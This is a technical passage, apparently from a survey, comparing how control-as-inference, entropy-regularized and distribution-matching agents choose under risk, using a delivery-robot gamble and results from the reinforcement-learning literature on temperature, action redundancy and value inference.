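Suppose that the delivery robot can take a road, which always takes 4 minutes, or a drawbridge, which takes 2 minutes if the bridge is down and 12 otherwise. The bridge is down with probability 0.2. The expected rewards are −4 for the road and −10 for the bridge. With β = 1, however, the road succeeds with probability 0.018 and the bridge with probability 0.027. If the routes were equally likely beforehand, the robot takes the bridge with probability 0.60 after conditioning on success. Given that it takes the bridge and succeeds, the bridge is down with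 probability 0.9998.

The length of the delay hardly affects the chance of success. If a raised bridge made the trip take 100 minutes instead of 12, the chance would still be 0.027, because almost all of it comes from the cases in which the bridge is down. However bad an outcome is, it can't contribute less than zero to the chance of success. Levine warns that an agent of this kind may take extremely dangerous actions if they offer some chance of a high reward.

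### Holding the environment fixed

Levine's repair is to let inference change the agent's policy but not the environment. It has four steps:

1. Consider only trajectory distributions of the form q(τ) = p(s₁) · Π p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · π(aₜ | sₜ). The starting state and the transitions keep their true probabilities, and only the policy π can vary.
2. Choose the policy that minimizes the KL divergence from q to the exact posterior over trajectories. The true transition probabilities appear in both distributions and cancel. What remains is to maximize βE[R] plus the expected entropy of the policy, added up over the steps.
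3. Start from the last step. The best policy there is π(a | s) ∝ exp(βr(s, a)), and the value of the state is V(s) = ln Σ exp(βr(s, a)), summed over the actions.
4. Work backwards. At each earlier step, compute Q(s, a) = βr(s, a) + E[V(s′)] for every action, then V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)). The policy is π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Exact conditioning uses βr(s, a) + ln E[exp(V(s′))] in the last step of this procedure. The repair replaces ln E[exp(V(s′))], an optimistic average over next states, with the ordinary average E[V(s′)]. This lowers the probability of the gamble from 0.59 to 0.475 and the probability that the robot takes the bridge from 0.60 to 0.0025. The agent still gambles almost half the time because the objective still includes the policy's entropy, which rewards random action.

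The repair uses variational inference, which approximates a difficult distribution with a simpler one. People usually restrict the approximation because the exact answer would take too long to compute, and they regard the remaining error as a drawback. Here the restriction is meant to remove the part of the score that depended on imaginary luck. In the example, that part is the gap between the exact log probability of success, −0.81, and the repaired model's lower bound, −1.05.

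*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026) presents the same derivation and notes that there may be no policy that produces the exact posterior. For example, the robot can choose the bridge, but it cannot make the bridge be down 99.98% of the time. The best it can do is find the policy whose trajectories are closest to the posterior.

Which policy counts as closest depends on the order of the distributions in the KL divergence. Levine's order gives the gamble a probability of 0.475. With the order reversed, the best policy has the same action probabilities as the exact posterior, so the gamble again has a probability of 0.59. Blumenthal and colleagues use Levine's order because it requires only samples from the agent's own policy, which the agent can produce by acting.

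### The planning correction

In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) remove the bonus for random action. They write several types of inference as maximizing E_q[ln f] plus an entropy term, where f is the product of the environment's probabilities and exp(βR), and q is any distribution over trajectories. The entropy term determines the type of inference. (They write λ for β.)

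Exact conditioning uses the full entropy of q. At each step, this is the entropy of the action given the state plus the entropy of the next state given the state and action. The planning correction drops only the action entropy.

The proof starts from the maximum of ln E[exp(βR)] over all policies. The Gibbs identity turns this into a maximization over both q and the policy π. The policy appears only in the average of ln π(a | s) under q, which is highest when π equals q's action probabilities. The average is then minus the action entropy, so it cancels the action entropy term in the full expression.

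The result is a policy that maximizes the chance of success and no longer randomizes for the sake of it. But it is still risk-seeking, and at β = 1 it takes the gamble every time. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show what would remove the optimism as well by rewriting the objective as

E_q[R] − (1/β) · KL(imagined environment ‖ true environment)

where the divergence covers the starting state and all the transitions. As β approaches zero, the price of imagining a luckier environment becomes infinite. In the limit, the agent uses the true probabilities and maximizes expected reward.

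In exact conditioning, lowering β also makes the actions more random. At β = 0.1 the agent prefers the safe action but chooses it with probability only 0.501. Rosas and colleagues separate the two effects by using one inverse temperature for actions and another for chance events. At the settings below, their formula reproduces all the methods discussed so far.

| Method | β for actions | β for chance events | Probability of the gamble |
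|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditioning | 1 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Levine's repair | 1 | approaches 0 | 0.475 |
| Planning correction | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| Expected-utility maximization | infinite | approaches 0 | 0 |

So Levine's repair and the planning correction each fix a different problem, and an agent needs both to choose as an expected-utility maximizer does.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also tested an approximate planning algorithm based on their correction. On 5,000 small, randomly generated problems, it chose better actions than the other types of inference when the environment was highly random, but exact searches for the single best trajectory or action sequence did better when it was nearly deterministic. The agent in these problems received either the full reward at the end or nothing, so maximizing the chance of success and maximizing expected reward ranked policies the same way.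 This meant the tests couldn't show any harm from risk-seeking.

They did show the value of reacting to events. In one problem, the agent could give up some reward to change its environment so that it had less need to react. A rival method, which looks for the best fixed sequence of actions, did this and earned a reward of 0.33. The new algorithm left the environment unchanged, responded to what happened and earned 1.

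### Uncertainty about the environment itself

So far, the agent has known the probabilities of its environment. In reinforcement learning it usually has to learn them, so an action may be worth taking for the information it provides. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) objected in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that the standard model ignores uncertainty about these probabilities.

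Their first example, Problem 1, has N actions and many rounds. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers these equally likely. The other actions give slightly less than 1. The measure of performance is regret, the total reward the agent loses by not knowing from the start which case it is in.

The best strategy is to try action 2 once. If it gives 2, the agent keeps choosing it and has lost nothing. If it gives −2, the agent has lost 3 compared with action 1, and it chooses action 1 from then on. The average regret is 1.5. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one of the two cases at random in each round, according to its beliefs, and acts as if that case were true. This does almost as well, with an average regret of 2.

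Soft Q-learning, an algorithm based on the repaired model, replaces each unknown reward with its estimated average. For action 2 this average is 0, so the action looks worse than all the others. With N = 10 and β = 1, the agent chooses it with a probability of about 0.04 and so takes about 25 rounds on average to try it. A higher β makes the action even less likely to be chosen. Even with the best β, which is close to zero, the regret grows in proportion to N.

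O'Donoghue and colleagues found the same weakness in DeepSea, a grid in which the agent has to move right at every step to reach the only large reward. Soft Q-learning failed on large grids, both with lookup tables and with small neural networks. They acknowledged that algorithms in this family often work very well when exploration is not the main difficulty. Their objection doesn't apply to the repaired model when it is used for control in a known environment.

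Their remedy was K-learning, which O'Donoghue had introduced in 2018. It scores an action by ln E[exp(βQ)], where Q is the total reward the action would lead to under the best later choices, and the expectation is over the agent's beliefs about the environment. At β = 1, action 2 has a certainty equivalent of 1.33, compared with 1 for action 1. With N = 10, the agent chooses action 2 with probability 0.13 at β = 1 and 0.53 at β = 3. K-learning's average regret in Problem 1 is at most 2.2.

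This is the same risk-seeking formula, applied to a different kind of uncertainty. If the robot takes the bridge because it overestimates its luck, it will keep losing time, since the bridge will be up just as often tomorrow. But an agent that tries action 2 learns what the action does and can use that knowledge in every later round.

*Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023) develops the idea for neural networks. If the agent's beliefs about a reward follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the certainty equivalent is μ + βσ²/2. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as the agent gathers data. Anyone inferring an agent's goals from its early behaviour could easily mistake this bonus for a preference for particular outcomes.

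The method also chooses β automatically by treating learning as a game between two players. One adjusts the policy to maximize the optimistic value, while the other adjusts β to minimize it. O'Donoghue proves that the solution limits the agent's expected regret. In the DeepSea experiments, the resulting agent outperformed neural-network versions of Thompson sampling.

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) defines a state and action as optimal if the best policy for the true environment would reach that state and take that action there. The agent doesn't know the true environment, so it can only use its beliefs to assign a probability that a state and action are optimal.

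A chain of L states illustrates the definition. At each state the agent can leave, for a reward of 0, or move right, for a very small negative reward. The last state gives a reward of either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. The expected reward there is 0, so soft Q-learning moves right about half the time at each state. With 20 states, it must move right 19 times in a row to reach the last one, which takes about 500,000 attempts.

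Choosing each action with the probability that it is the best one in the current state doesn't help, because this probability is also one half everywhere. The agent has to take into account how it reached that state. Moving right once makes sense only if the last state gives +1, and in that case the agent should go all the way. If a policy conditions on its earlier moves having been optimal, it moves right with probability 0.5 at the first state and with certainty after that. It reaches the end in two attempts on average, as does Thompson sampling.

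These probabilities are usually too hard to compute, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate them with a method they name VAPOR. Let P be the probability that a given state and action are optimal, and let σ measure the agent's uncertainty about the reward there. They show that, if the pair is optimal, its expected reward is at most

E[r] + σ · √(−2 ln P)

VAPOR chooses the probabilities that maximize the sum of these bounds, each weighted by its P. In the chain example, it reaches the last state on the first attempt. Each bound comes from minimizing σ²/(2T) − T · ln P over a temperature T, and the first term is K-learning's bonus with 1/T in place of β. VAPOR sets a separate temperature for every state and action, while K-learning uses one for the whole problem.

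## Does temperature change what the agent wants?

Multiplying every utility by 10 doesn't change an expected-utility maximizer's preferences, but it changes how often a softmax agent takes each action. If an agent chooses between the safe action and the gamble by applying a softmax with β = 1 to their expected utilities, it takes the gamble with probability 0.475. Multiplying the utilities by 10 lowers this probability to 0.27, and multiplying them by 100 lowers it to about 0.00005. Raising β by the same factors gives the same probabilities, so we could describe the change as either a stronger goal or a lower temperature.

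### Scale and temperature

In a single choice, a softmax agent's log odds are proportional to the difference in expected utility:

ln [π(a)/π(b)] = β · [EU(a) − EU(b)]

An observer can estimate the left-hand side by counting choices, but this gives only the product of β and the difference in utility. Longer tasks don't help separate the two, because rewards enter the repaired version of control as inference only as βr. Suppose one delivery robot has rewards r and inverse temperature β, and another has rewards 10r and inverse temperature β/10. Both robots have the same policy in every environment, so an observer can't tell them apart by their choices. The same is true when β also sets the agent's attitude to risk. Levine notes that an explicit temperature adds no generality, because a designer can multiply its inverse into the reward.

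Suppose one robot takes the shorter of two routes 73% of the time (log odds of 1) when the difference is one minute, and a second robot does so 88% of the time (log odds of 2). The second robot may care twice as much about a minute, or it may care equally and choose less randomly. Comparisons within one robot avoid this ambiguity. If the first robot chooses the quieter of two equally long routes with log odds of 0.5, quiet is worth half a minute to it, whatever β is. As with a stored preference distribution, an unknown β does not distort the recovered utility function if the agent applies a softmax to expected utilities.

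### The entropy bonus

A softmax agent takes the gamble almost half the time although the gamble is worse, so it can't be maximizing expected utility alone. To see what it does maximize, let π* be the softmax policy and Z the sum of exp(β · EU(a)) over the actions. For any policy π, the algebra behind Todorov's biased coin then gives

Σ π(a) · [EU(a) − (1/β) · ln π(a)] = (1/β) · ln Z − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π*)

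The right-hand side is largest when π = π*, where it equals (1/β) · ln Z, the soft value of the choice. The agent therefore acts as if each action came with a bonus of −ln π(a)/β, which is larger for actions it takes less often. The average bonus under the policy is the policy's entropy divided by β.

With β = 1, an agent that always takes the safe action scores 1, and one that always gambles scores 0.9. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between them scores 0.95 + 0.69 = 1.64, more than either. No expected-utility maximizer can have this preference, because the expected utility of a mixture lies between those of its parts. The bonus also grows without limit as π(a) approaches zero, so at any finite β the agent gives every action some probability.

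Rosas and colleagues write the bonus as an extra term in the reward, but unlike most rewards, it doesn't depend only on what happens. The robot could drive down the same street at the same speed on two days and receive different bonuses because it was more likely to choose another street on one of them. We could include the policy's probabilities in the description of the outcome and assign utilities to them, but if we allow this for any agent, expected utility theory no longer rules out any pattern of choice.

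In a single choice, changing the temperature never changes which action is most likely. Over several steps it can, because the soft value includes a bonus for each choice still to come. Suppose the robot can take a direct street with a reward of −3 or a ring road with a reward of −4, and the ring road has three points where the robot must pick between two equally good lanes. Each pick adds (ln 2)/β to the soft value. With β = 1, the ring road is worth −4 + 2.08 = −1.92, and the robot takes it with probability 0.75. The direct street is more likely only when β exceeds 2.08. An observer who inferred the robot's rewards from its route without allowing for the bonus would wrongly conclude that the ring road had the higher reward.

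Entropy bonuses can hurt performance on tasks that require precision. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) studied control problems in which entropy-maximizing algorithms failed but algorithms without the bonus learned the task. They concluded that rewarding entropy helps exploration and robustness but can lead the agent away from solutions that require precise, nearly deterministic action.

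### Counting actions

The lanes are an example of a more general problem. Together, n identical copies of an action with expected utility EU(a) contribute n · exp(β · EU(a)) to Z, the same as a single action with expected utility EU(a) + (ln n)/β. The number of copies doesn't matter to an expected-utility maximizer, but it changes a softmax agent's choice probabilities.

Suppose the agent has one button for the safe action and two for the gamble. With β = 1, the second button raises the total probability of gambling from 0.475 to 0.64, so the agent is now more likely to choose the worse option. Adding the button has the same effect as raising the gamble's utility by (ln 2)/β. Since that utility is only 0.1 below the safe action's, the agent favours the gamble whenever β is below 6.9. With 100 buttons for the gamble, it would do so whenever β was below 46.

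Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect in a world of four rooms. The agent started in the bottom right corner and earned a reward of 1 if it reached the top left corner within 100 steps. It could move up, down or left, and it had n identical actions for moving right. As n increased, an agent trained with soft actor-critic, a standard entropy-maximizing algorithm, stopped reaching the goal and stayed near its start. With 35 copies, an agent that gave every action the same probability would move right 92% of the time and left less than 3%.

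Baram and colleagues replaced the entropy of actions with the entropy of the next state. When each action's result is certain, this amounts to adding up the probabilities of all actions that lead to the same state before taking the logarithm. To identify these actions, the agent trains a model to predict the action from the states before and after it. If several actions are plausible predictions, they are probably copies. The resulting agent reached the goal despite the extra actions. In simulated robot tasks, the method helped mainly when rewards were rare and made little difference when the agent received a reward at every step.

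Another repair is to penalize departures from a reference policy π₀, which gives the agent's default probability for each action. The agent then maximizes

Σ π(a) · EU(a) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

and the best policy is π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(β · EU(a)). If we add copies of an action, we divide its default probability among them. Each of n copies gets π₀(a)/n, so their combined weight is the same as before. In the example, we would give the safe button a default probability of 0.5 and each gamble button 0.25, which brings the probability of gambling back to 0.475.

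The repair works only if we first decide which actions count as the same. A uniform reference policy over the three buttons would give each a default probability of 1/3 and bring back the original problem, because the KL divergence from a uniform distribution is a constant minus the entropy. A reference policy also makes utilities harder to recover. We can now infer only β · EU(a) + ln π₀(a) from the agent's choices, so a frequent action may be valuable or merely habitual. Observing the same agent at several temperatures would help to separate the two. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (Honda, 2025) shows that, for robot controllers, a higher temperature pulls behaviour towards the default and a lower one concentrates it on the optimal actions.

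Some algorithms learn the reference policy. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (2019) replaces the uniform reference implicit in soft actor-critic with the agent's average distribution over actions. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simpler algorithm that starts from a uniform reference and shifts it a little towards each action the agent takes. When the reference matches the agent's average behaviour, the expected penalty is the mutual information between states and actions, which measures how much the action depends on the state. Adding copies of an action doesn't change the mutual information if the agent divides its choices among them the same way in every state.

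### Why might an agent randomize?

Different theories explain the same softmax in different ways, and the explanation determines whether the temperature is part of the agent's goal.

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) treats 1/β as the cost of processing one unit of information. For example, an antelope that considered every escape route before running would be eaten before it finished. The argument starts from a gas molecule that moves freely in a box. Confining the molecule to a fraction p of the box with a piston takes work proportional to −ln p. Ortega and Braun then derive the general cost of moving to a more specific state of information. They use much the same requirements as in their derivation of desirability, but reverse the order so that less probable changes cost more. The resulting cost is −(1/β) · ln p,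 where p is the probability of the change.

In this theory, a decision changes the agent's default probabilities π₀ to new probabilities π, with an average penalty of (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀). As β approaches infinity, the agent always takes the best action, and at β = 0 it follows its defaults. A negative β describes an "anti-rational" agent that prefers bad outcomes. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making* (2021) applies the theory to markets, treating divergence from prior beliefs as the cost of acquiring information.

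The divergence measures how far the agent's probabilities move from the reference policy, which need not reflect how much thinking it took to choose them. If the reference policy turns left or right with equal probability, a robot that always turns left without looking has a divergence of ln 2, while one that calculates for an hour and then tosses a fair coin to choose its turn has a divergence of zero. The theory still predicts that giving the agent more time or computing power should raise β and leave its utilities unchanged.

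In *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (2015), the economists Drew Fudenberg, Ryota Iijima and Tomasz Strzalecki studied a broader family of models, where an agent maximizes expected utility minus a cost that depends on its choice probabilities. An entropy cost gives the softmax, and other costs give other choice rules. They found conditions under which observed choice frequencies fit such a model. They also showed that an agent that is unsure of its own utility function and averse to that uncertainty can behave the same way, so choice frequencies that fit the model are not evidence that the agent enjoys randomness.

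In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay attributed random choice to limited attention. Their agent doesn't know the payoffs of its actions and can study them before choosing, but studying reduces its utility in proportion to the information it gains. Its best strategy is a softmax weighted by a reference policy, the agent's own average choice distribution. The agent treats identical actions as one, so duplicating an action doesn't raise the total probability of choosing it. If the agent already knows the payoffs, it takes the best action, so the randomness in its choices comes from information it chose not to acquire.

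A third explanation is that randomizing insures the agent against errors in its rewards. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove that an agent with a KL penalty behaves as if an adversary could see its policy and then subtract an amount Δ(a) from the reward for each action, subject to

Σ π₀(a) · exp(βΔ(a)) ≤ 1

Under this constraint, the adversary can lower some rewards substantially only if it raises others. Its most damaging choice is Δ(a) = (1/β) · ln [π(a)/π₀(a)], which lowers the rewards for actions that the agent takes more often than the reference policy does. Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy takes each action half the time. Against the softmax policy, the adversary lowers the reward for the safe action from 1 to 0.951 and raises the reward for the gamble from 0.9 to 0.951, so the agent gets 0.951 whichever it chooses.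 Always taking the safe action would give slightly higher expected utility without the adversary, but the adversary could then push the agent's reward down to 0.307.

Brekelmans and colleagues also trained agents in a grid where picking up a pill gave a reward of 5 and stepping into water gave a reward of -1. When the agent was next to the pill, the imaginary adversary reduced the reward for moving towards the pill and increased the rewards for moving up or down towards the water. A higher temperature protected the agent against larger changes to the rewards, but lowered the value it could guarantee.

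Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine had given a similar account in 2021, using entropy without a reference policy. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that leaving π₀ out of the constraint has strange consequences. The amount the adversary subtracts from each reward in the worst case becomes (1/β) · ln π(a), which is never positive, so the adversary can't lower any reward under the agent's policy. In the example it would raise both rewards to 1.64. Leaving the rewards unchanged would also break the constraint. When the reference is uniform, the agent's best policy is the same in both versions, so this part of the disagreement is about what the policy protects against, not how the agent acts.

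We can separate the three explanations by offering the agent a free adviser that would always choose the safe action for it. Suppose again that β = 1 and that any reference policy is uniform. An agent that randomizes to save effort should accept, because its own choice is worth 0.951 after costs and the adviser's is worth 1. An agent that values randomness for its own sake should refuse, because its own choice is worth 1.64 and the adviser's is worth 1. An agent that is insuring itself against errors in its rewards should also refuse, because the adviser's choice guarantees only 0.307, though it should accept if shown that the rewards are correct.

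Temperature is part of the agent's goal in the ordinary sense only for the agent that likes randomness. For the agent that saves effort, temperature describes a limitation it would rather not have. For the insured agent, it describes how large an error in the reward function the agent is prepared for. We might count this as part of the agent's values in a broad sense, but it is not a utility attached to any outcome.

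### Two precisions in active inference

Active inference has two parameters of this kind, and the literature calls both precision. The first is β in the preference distribution p̃. The second, which we write as κ, applies when the agent chooses among plans. Each plan π gets a probability proportional to exp(−κG(π)), where G is expected free energy. The standard scheme described earlier has κ = 1.

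If the plans offer no information, G(π) is −βE[r] plus a constant, so the probability of a plan is proportional to exp(κβE[r]). Choices then depend only on the product κβ, so doubling β has the same effect as doubling κ. If the plans also differ in expected information gain I, the exponent becomes κβE[r] + κI. Then β sets how much reward counts relative to information, while κ only changes how random the choice among plans is.

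κ can still affect which action the agent takes, because the agent adds up the probabilities of all plans that begin with the same action. Suppose turning left begins one plan with G = 1, and turning right begins two plans with G = 1.5 each. With κ = 1, the totals are proportional to 0.37 for left and 0.45 for right, so the agent turns right, although the best plan begins with a left turn. With κ = 2, they are proportional to 0.14 and 0.10, so it turns left. This is the same counting problem as in the button example, but with plans instead of buttons.

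### Temperature in trained systems

Trained agents often have many redundant actions. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, examined agents trained on eight video games with randomly generated levels. Each game offers 15 actions, but only 4 to 11 have different effects. Between 32% and 66% of the agents' policy entropy was spread over actions that did the same thing. Treating all of the entropy as indecision would greatly overestimate how undecided the agents were.

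Using the same trained networks on new levels, Keshari also compared sampling actions from the policy with always taking the most probable action, which corresponds to a temperature of zero. The table gives average scores for four of the games.

| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
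| fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In miner, removing the randomness made a competent agent worse than one that pressed buttons at random, while in fruitbot it improved the score. One possible cause is that several buttons make the same move, which can split a good move's probability so that a worse move with only one button comes out on top. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before picking the most probable group. This changed the chosen group on 38% of steps in miner and 73% in heist, but the scores stayed below random play in both games. A deterministic agent may instead get stuck repeating a failing move that a random agent would eventually escape, though Keshari didn't isolate this mechanism. These policies are not exact softmaxes of known utilities, but the results are a reason not to assume that an agent's most probable action shows what it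 wants.

In *Beyond Action Entropy*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a system to repair computer models of an organism's metabolism by adding and removing chemical reactions. Many different edits amount to the same repair, so an entropy bonus favours repairs that the system can write in many ways. They proved that a measure of diversity ignores how probability is divided among equivalent edits exactly when it depends only on the total probability of each repair. They then trained one version of the system to spread its attempts over different repairs instead of different edits.

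On 2,212 metabolic models not seen in training, the version without a diversity bonus found a successful repair within 32 attempts for 17.9% of models, compared with 17.1% for the version with an ordinary entropy bonus and 20.1% for the version with a bonus for different repairs. The gap between the first two is smaller than the variation between training runs. The third version also discouraged repairs that closely resembled others in the same batch and gave extra credit for newly discovered successes, so merging equivalent edits may not account for all of the improvement. It found an average of 0.57 distinct successful repairs per model, compared with 0.50 without a bonus and 0.48 with the ordinary one.

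Users of a language model usually set the temperature when they generate text, after training has finished. At a sampling temperature T, the program raises the probability of each next token to the power 1/T and normalizes the results. The number of ways to word an answer then matters in the same way as the number of buttons. Suppose a model gives "yes", "yeah" and "sure" a probability of 0.2 each and "no" a probability of 0.4. It answers with some form of "yes" 60% of the time at T = 1 and 43% of the time at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the answer is always "no". The two answers are equally likely at a temperature of about 0.63. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent wordings before applying the temperature would keep "yes" the more likely answer at every setting.

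## Is matching a preferred distribution the same as maximizing expected utility?

An agent can also pursue its goals by making its predicted outcomes match its preference distribution p̃ as closely as possible. Active inference agents do this when they observe the state directly, because their expected free energy is then the KL divergence from the predicted outcomes to p̃. Such an agent values unpredictable outcomes for their own sake, so it doesn't always maximize expected utility. With β = 1, it prefers the gamble to the safe action.

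### The entropy of outcomes

Let q be the distribution of outcomes that the agent predicts for an action. If p̃ is a softmax of the utilities, then

−KL(q ‖ p̃) = β · EU − ln Z + H(q)

The first two terms are the cross-entropy objective. The entropy H(q) is an additional term, which Da Costa and colleagues relate to keeping one's options open.

The safe action always gives the middling outcome, so its entropy is 0. The gamble's entropy is 0.688. Without the constant ln Z, the safe action scores β and the gamble scores 0.9β + 0.688, so the agent gambles whenever β is below 6.88. At β = 1, the divergence from p̃ is 1.41 for the safe action and 0.82 for the gamble.

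An agent that conditions on success gambles when β is above 0.20, so both agents gamble when β is between 0.20 and 6.88. The agent that conditions on success gambles because it assumes it will be lucky, while the other gambles because the gamble's result is hard to predict. Raising β therefore makes the first agent more inclined to gamble and the other less.

The entropy makes no difference if the outcomes of all actions are equally unpredictable, or if they are all certain. Da Costa and colleagues illustrate distribution matching with a bell-shaped prediction that the agent can move but not widen or narrow. Here, matching p̃ and maximizing expected utility lead to the same choice.

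The two goals differ most when the agent can bring about any distribution it likes. An expected-utility maximizer would then choose the good outcome for sure. That choice has a divergence of 0.41 from p̃, so a distribution matcher would instead choose p̃ itself, which has a divergence of 0, and deliberately bring about the bad outcome 9% of the time. Distribution matching makes that 9% a target frequency, whereas in the cross-entropy objective it only measures how much worse the bad outcome is than the others.

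### The independence condition

Suppose the delivery robot is indifferent between leaving a parcel on the front porch and leaving it on the back porch. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, it must also be indifferent between either porch and a fair coin flip that decides between them. But the coin flip has entropy ln 2, while choosing either porch with certainty has entropy 0. A distribution matcher would therefore give up as much as (ln 2)/β in utility for the coin flip, which is 0.69 at β = 1 and 0.07 at β = 10. No utility function over the two porches can represent this preference.

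The agent's choice between the safe action and the gamble can also reverse if a coin toss decides whether the bad outcome replaces the result. The scores below use β = 1 and omit ln Z.

| Option | Expected utility | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gamble | 0.9 | 0.69 | 1.59 |
| Safe action if heads, bad outcome if tails | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| Gamble if heads, bad outcome if tails | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.98 |

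The agent prefers the gamble when there is no coin toss, but prefers the safe action when there is one. The toss already makes the bad outcome likely, and the gamble often leads to that same outcome, so the gamble adds less variety than the safe action does. This reversal happens at every β below 6.88.

The preference reversal disappears if we count the side the coin lands on as part of the outcome. The agent can then tell a bad outcome after heads from a bad outcome after tails, and it prefers the gamble in both versions of the choice. A distribution matcher's choices therefore depend on how much detail we use to describe outcomes.

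### Padding the world with extra variables

If every action had the same entropy, minimizing the KL divergence would be the same as maximizing expected utility. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* shows that we can make the entropies equal by adding variables to the description of the world. In Wentworth's example, an agent chooses whether a coin flip or a die roll determines some variable. We change the model so that the flip and the roll both always happen, and we include both results in the outcome. The agent's choice then affects which result gets copied into the variable, but not the total entropy.

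In the running example, we can imagine a wheel that spins whatever the agent does and comes up "win" with probability 0.45. The result determines whether the gamble leads to the good or the bad outcome, and has no effect if the agent takes the safe action. The extended outcome consists of the original outcome and the result of the wheel, and its entropy is 0.688 for both actions. We extend p̃ by giving "win" and "lose" probability 0.5 each, independently of the original outcome. At β = 1, the divergence is now 1.41 for the safe action and 1.51 for the gamble, so the safe action is better by 0.1, which is also its margin in expected utility.

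This works whenever the outcome is a fixed function of the action and a chance event that the action can't influence. If the outcome includes the result of that event, the total entropy is the entropy of the event. In a comment under the post, Edouard Harris formalized a variant in which the extra variable is independent of the original outcome. For the total to stay the same, the safe action must then come with more of this extra randomness than the gamble.

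The device assumes that the agent doesn't care about the added variables, which is why p̃ treats their values as equally likely. It also assumes that the agent tries to match the extended distribution. An agent already built to match p̃ over the original three outcomes still takes the gamble, even with a wheel spinning next to it. So we can rewrite any expected-utility problem with finitely many outcomes as a matching problem, but this doesn't turn a given distribution matcher into an expected-utility maximizer.

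### A utility function for small changes

The economist Mark Machina showed in 1982 that an agent can violate independence and still act like an expected-utility maximizer when it compares similar lotteries. Its preferences only have to be smooth, so that a straight line approximates them well over short distances. The slope of that line gives each outcome a local utility. For a distribution matcher whose current distribution is q*, differentiating −KL(q ‖ p̃) gives

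local utility of x = ln p̃(x) − ln q*(x)

up to a constant. An outcome has a high local utility if it is less frequent than p̃ requires.

Suppose β = 1 and the agent may randomize between the safe action and the gamble. Its best policy is to gamble 64% of the time, which gives the good, middling and bad outcomes probabilities of 0.29, 0.36 and 0.35. The local utilities of these outcomes are 0.83, −0.38 and −1.37, so both actions have an expected local utility of −0.38. An agent that maximized expected local utility would therefore be indifferent between the two actions and would have no reason to gamble exactly 64% of the time.

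Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that this is a general problem. They study agents whose goal depends on how often they visit each state and take each action there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent maximizes the sum of these frequencies weighted by reward. In a convex Markov decision process, the agent can minimize any convex function of them, such as a KL divergence. They show that for some of these goals, no fixed reward function has the same set of best policies. Any reward function has at least one best policy that never randomizes, but if the goal is to spread visits as evenly as possible, all such policies may fall short.

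The solution is to change the reward each round. A second player sets it to the local utility at the average of the agent's past behaviour, and the agent maximizes it with any standard algorithm. In the example, the agent gambles in a round if it has gambled less than 64% of the time so far, and otherwise takes the safe action. The average over rounds approaches the best policy, although no single round uses it. Under some conditions on the two players' algorithms, the remaining error after K rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. Zahavy and colleagues show that several existing methods work this way, including methods for imitating an expert's pattern of behaviour.

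Local utilities can mislead when the change is large. If someone offered the agent the good outcome for sure, the local utilities would predict an improvement of 1.21 over its best mix. But the divergence would rise slightly, from 0.38 to 0.41, so the agent would turn the offer down. If the agent could match p̃ exactly, q* would equal p̃ and every local utility would be zero, so an observer who offered the agent only small trades would conclude that it had no preferences.

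### Adding actions and history to the outcome

A different repair makes the entropy part of a fixed utility function. For a fixed sequence of actions, the entropy of the whole trajectory is the expected sum of −ln p(s′ | s, a) over its steps. This quantity is the surprise of each step, and it is large when an unlikely state follows an action. If the agent's model of the environment doesn't change, the surprise is a fixed function of the state, the action and the next state. Adding up

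βr(s′) − ln p(s′ | s, a)

over the steps therefore gives a utility for each trajectory, and its expected value ranks plans as the KL divergence does.

In the example with β = 1, the safe action followed by the middling outcome has a utility of 1. The gamble has a utility of 2 + 0.80 = 2.80 if the outcome is good and 0 + 0.60 = 0.60 if it is bad. Its expected utility is 1.59, the same as its earlier score. The agent gains nothing by tossing a coin to choose between the actions, since its expected utility would be the average of 1 and 1.59.

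Da Costa and colleagues note that the usual framework still applies when a reward depends on the previous state and action, because we can redefine the state to include them. If the agent learns about its environment as it acts, the probability of the next state depends on everything it has seen, so the outcome must include the full history. Rosas and colleagues describe adding information to the state as a general way to restore step-by-step planning when rewards depend on the past.

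However, utilities now depend on probabilities. The good outcome is worth 2.80 after the gamble but 2 after an action that guarantees it. If the gamble gave the good outcome 90% of the time, that outcome would be worth 2.11. We would need a new utility function every time the odds changed, so we couldn't use the function from one environment to predict the agent's choices in another unless we also knew p̃ and the new odds.

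### The limit of infinite β

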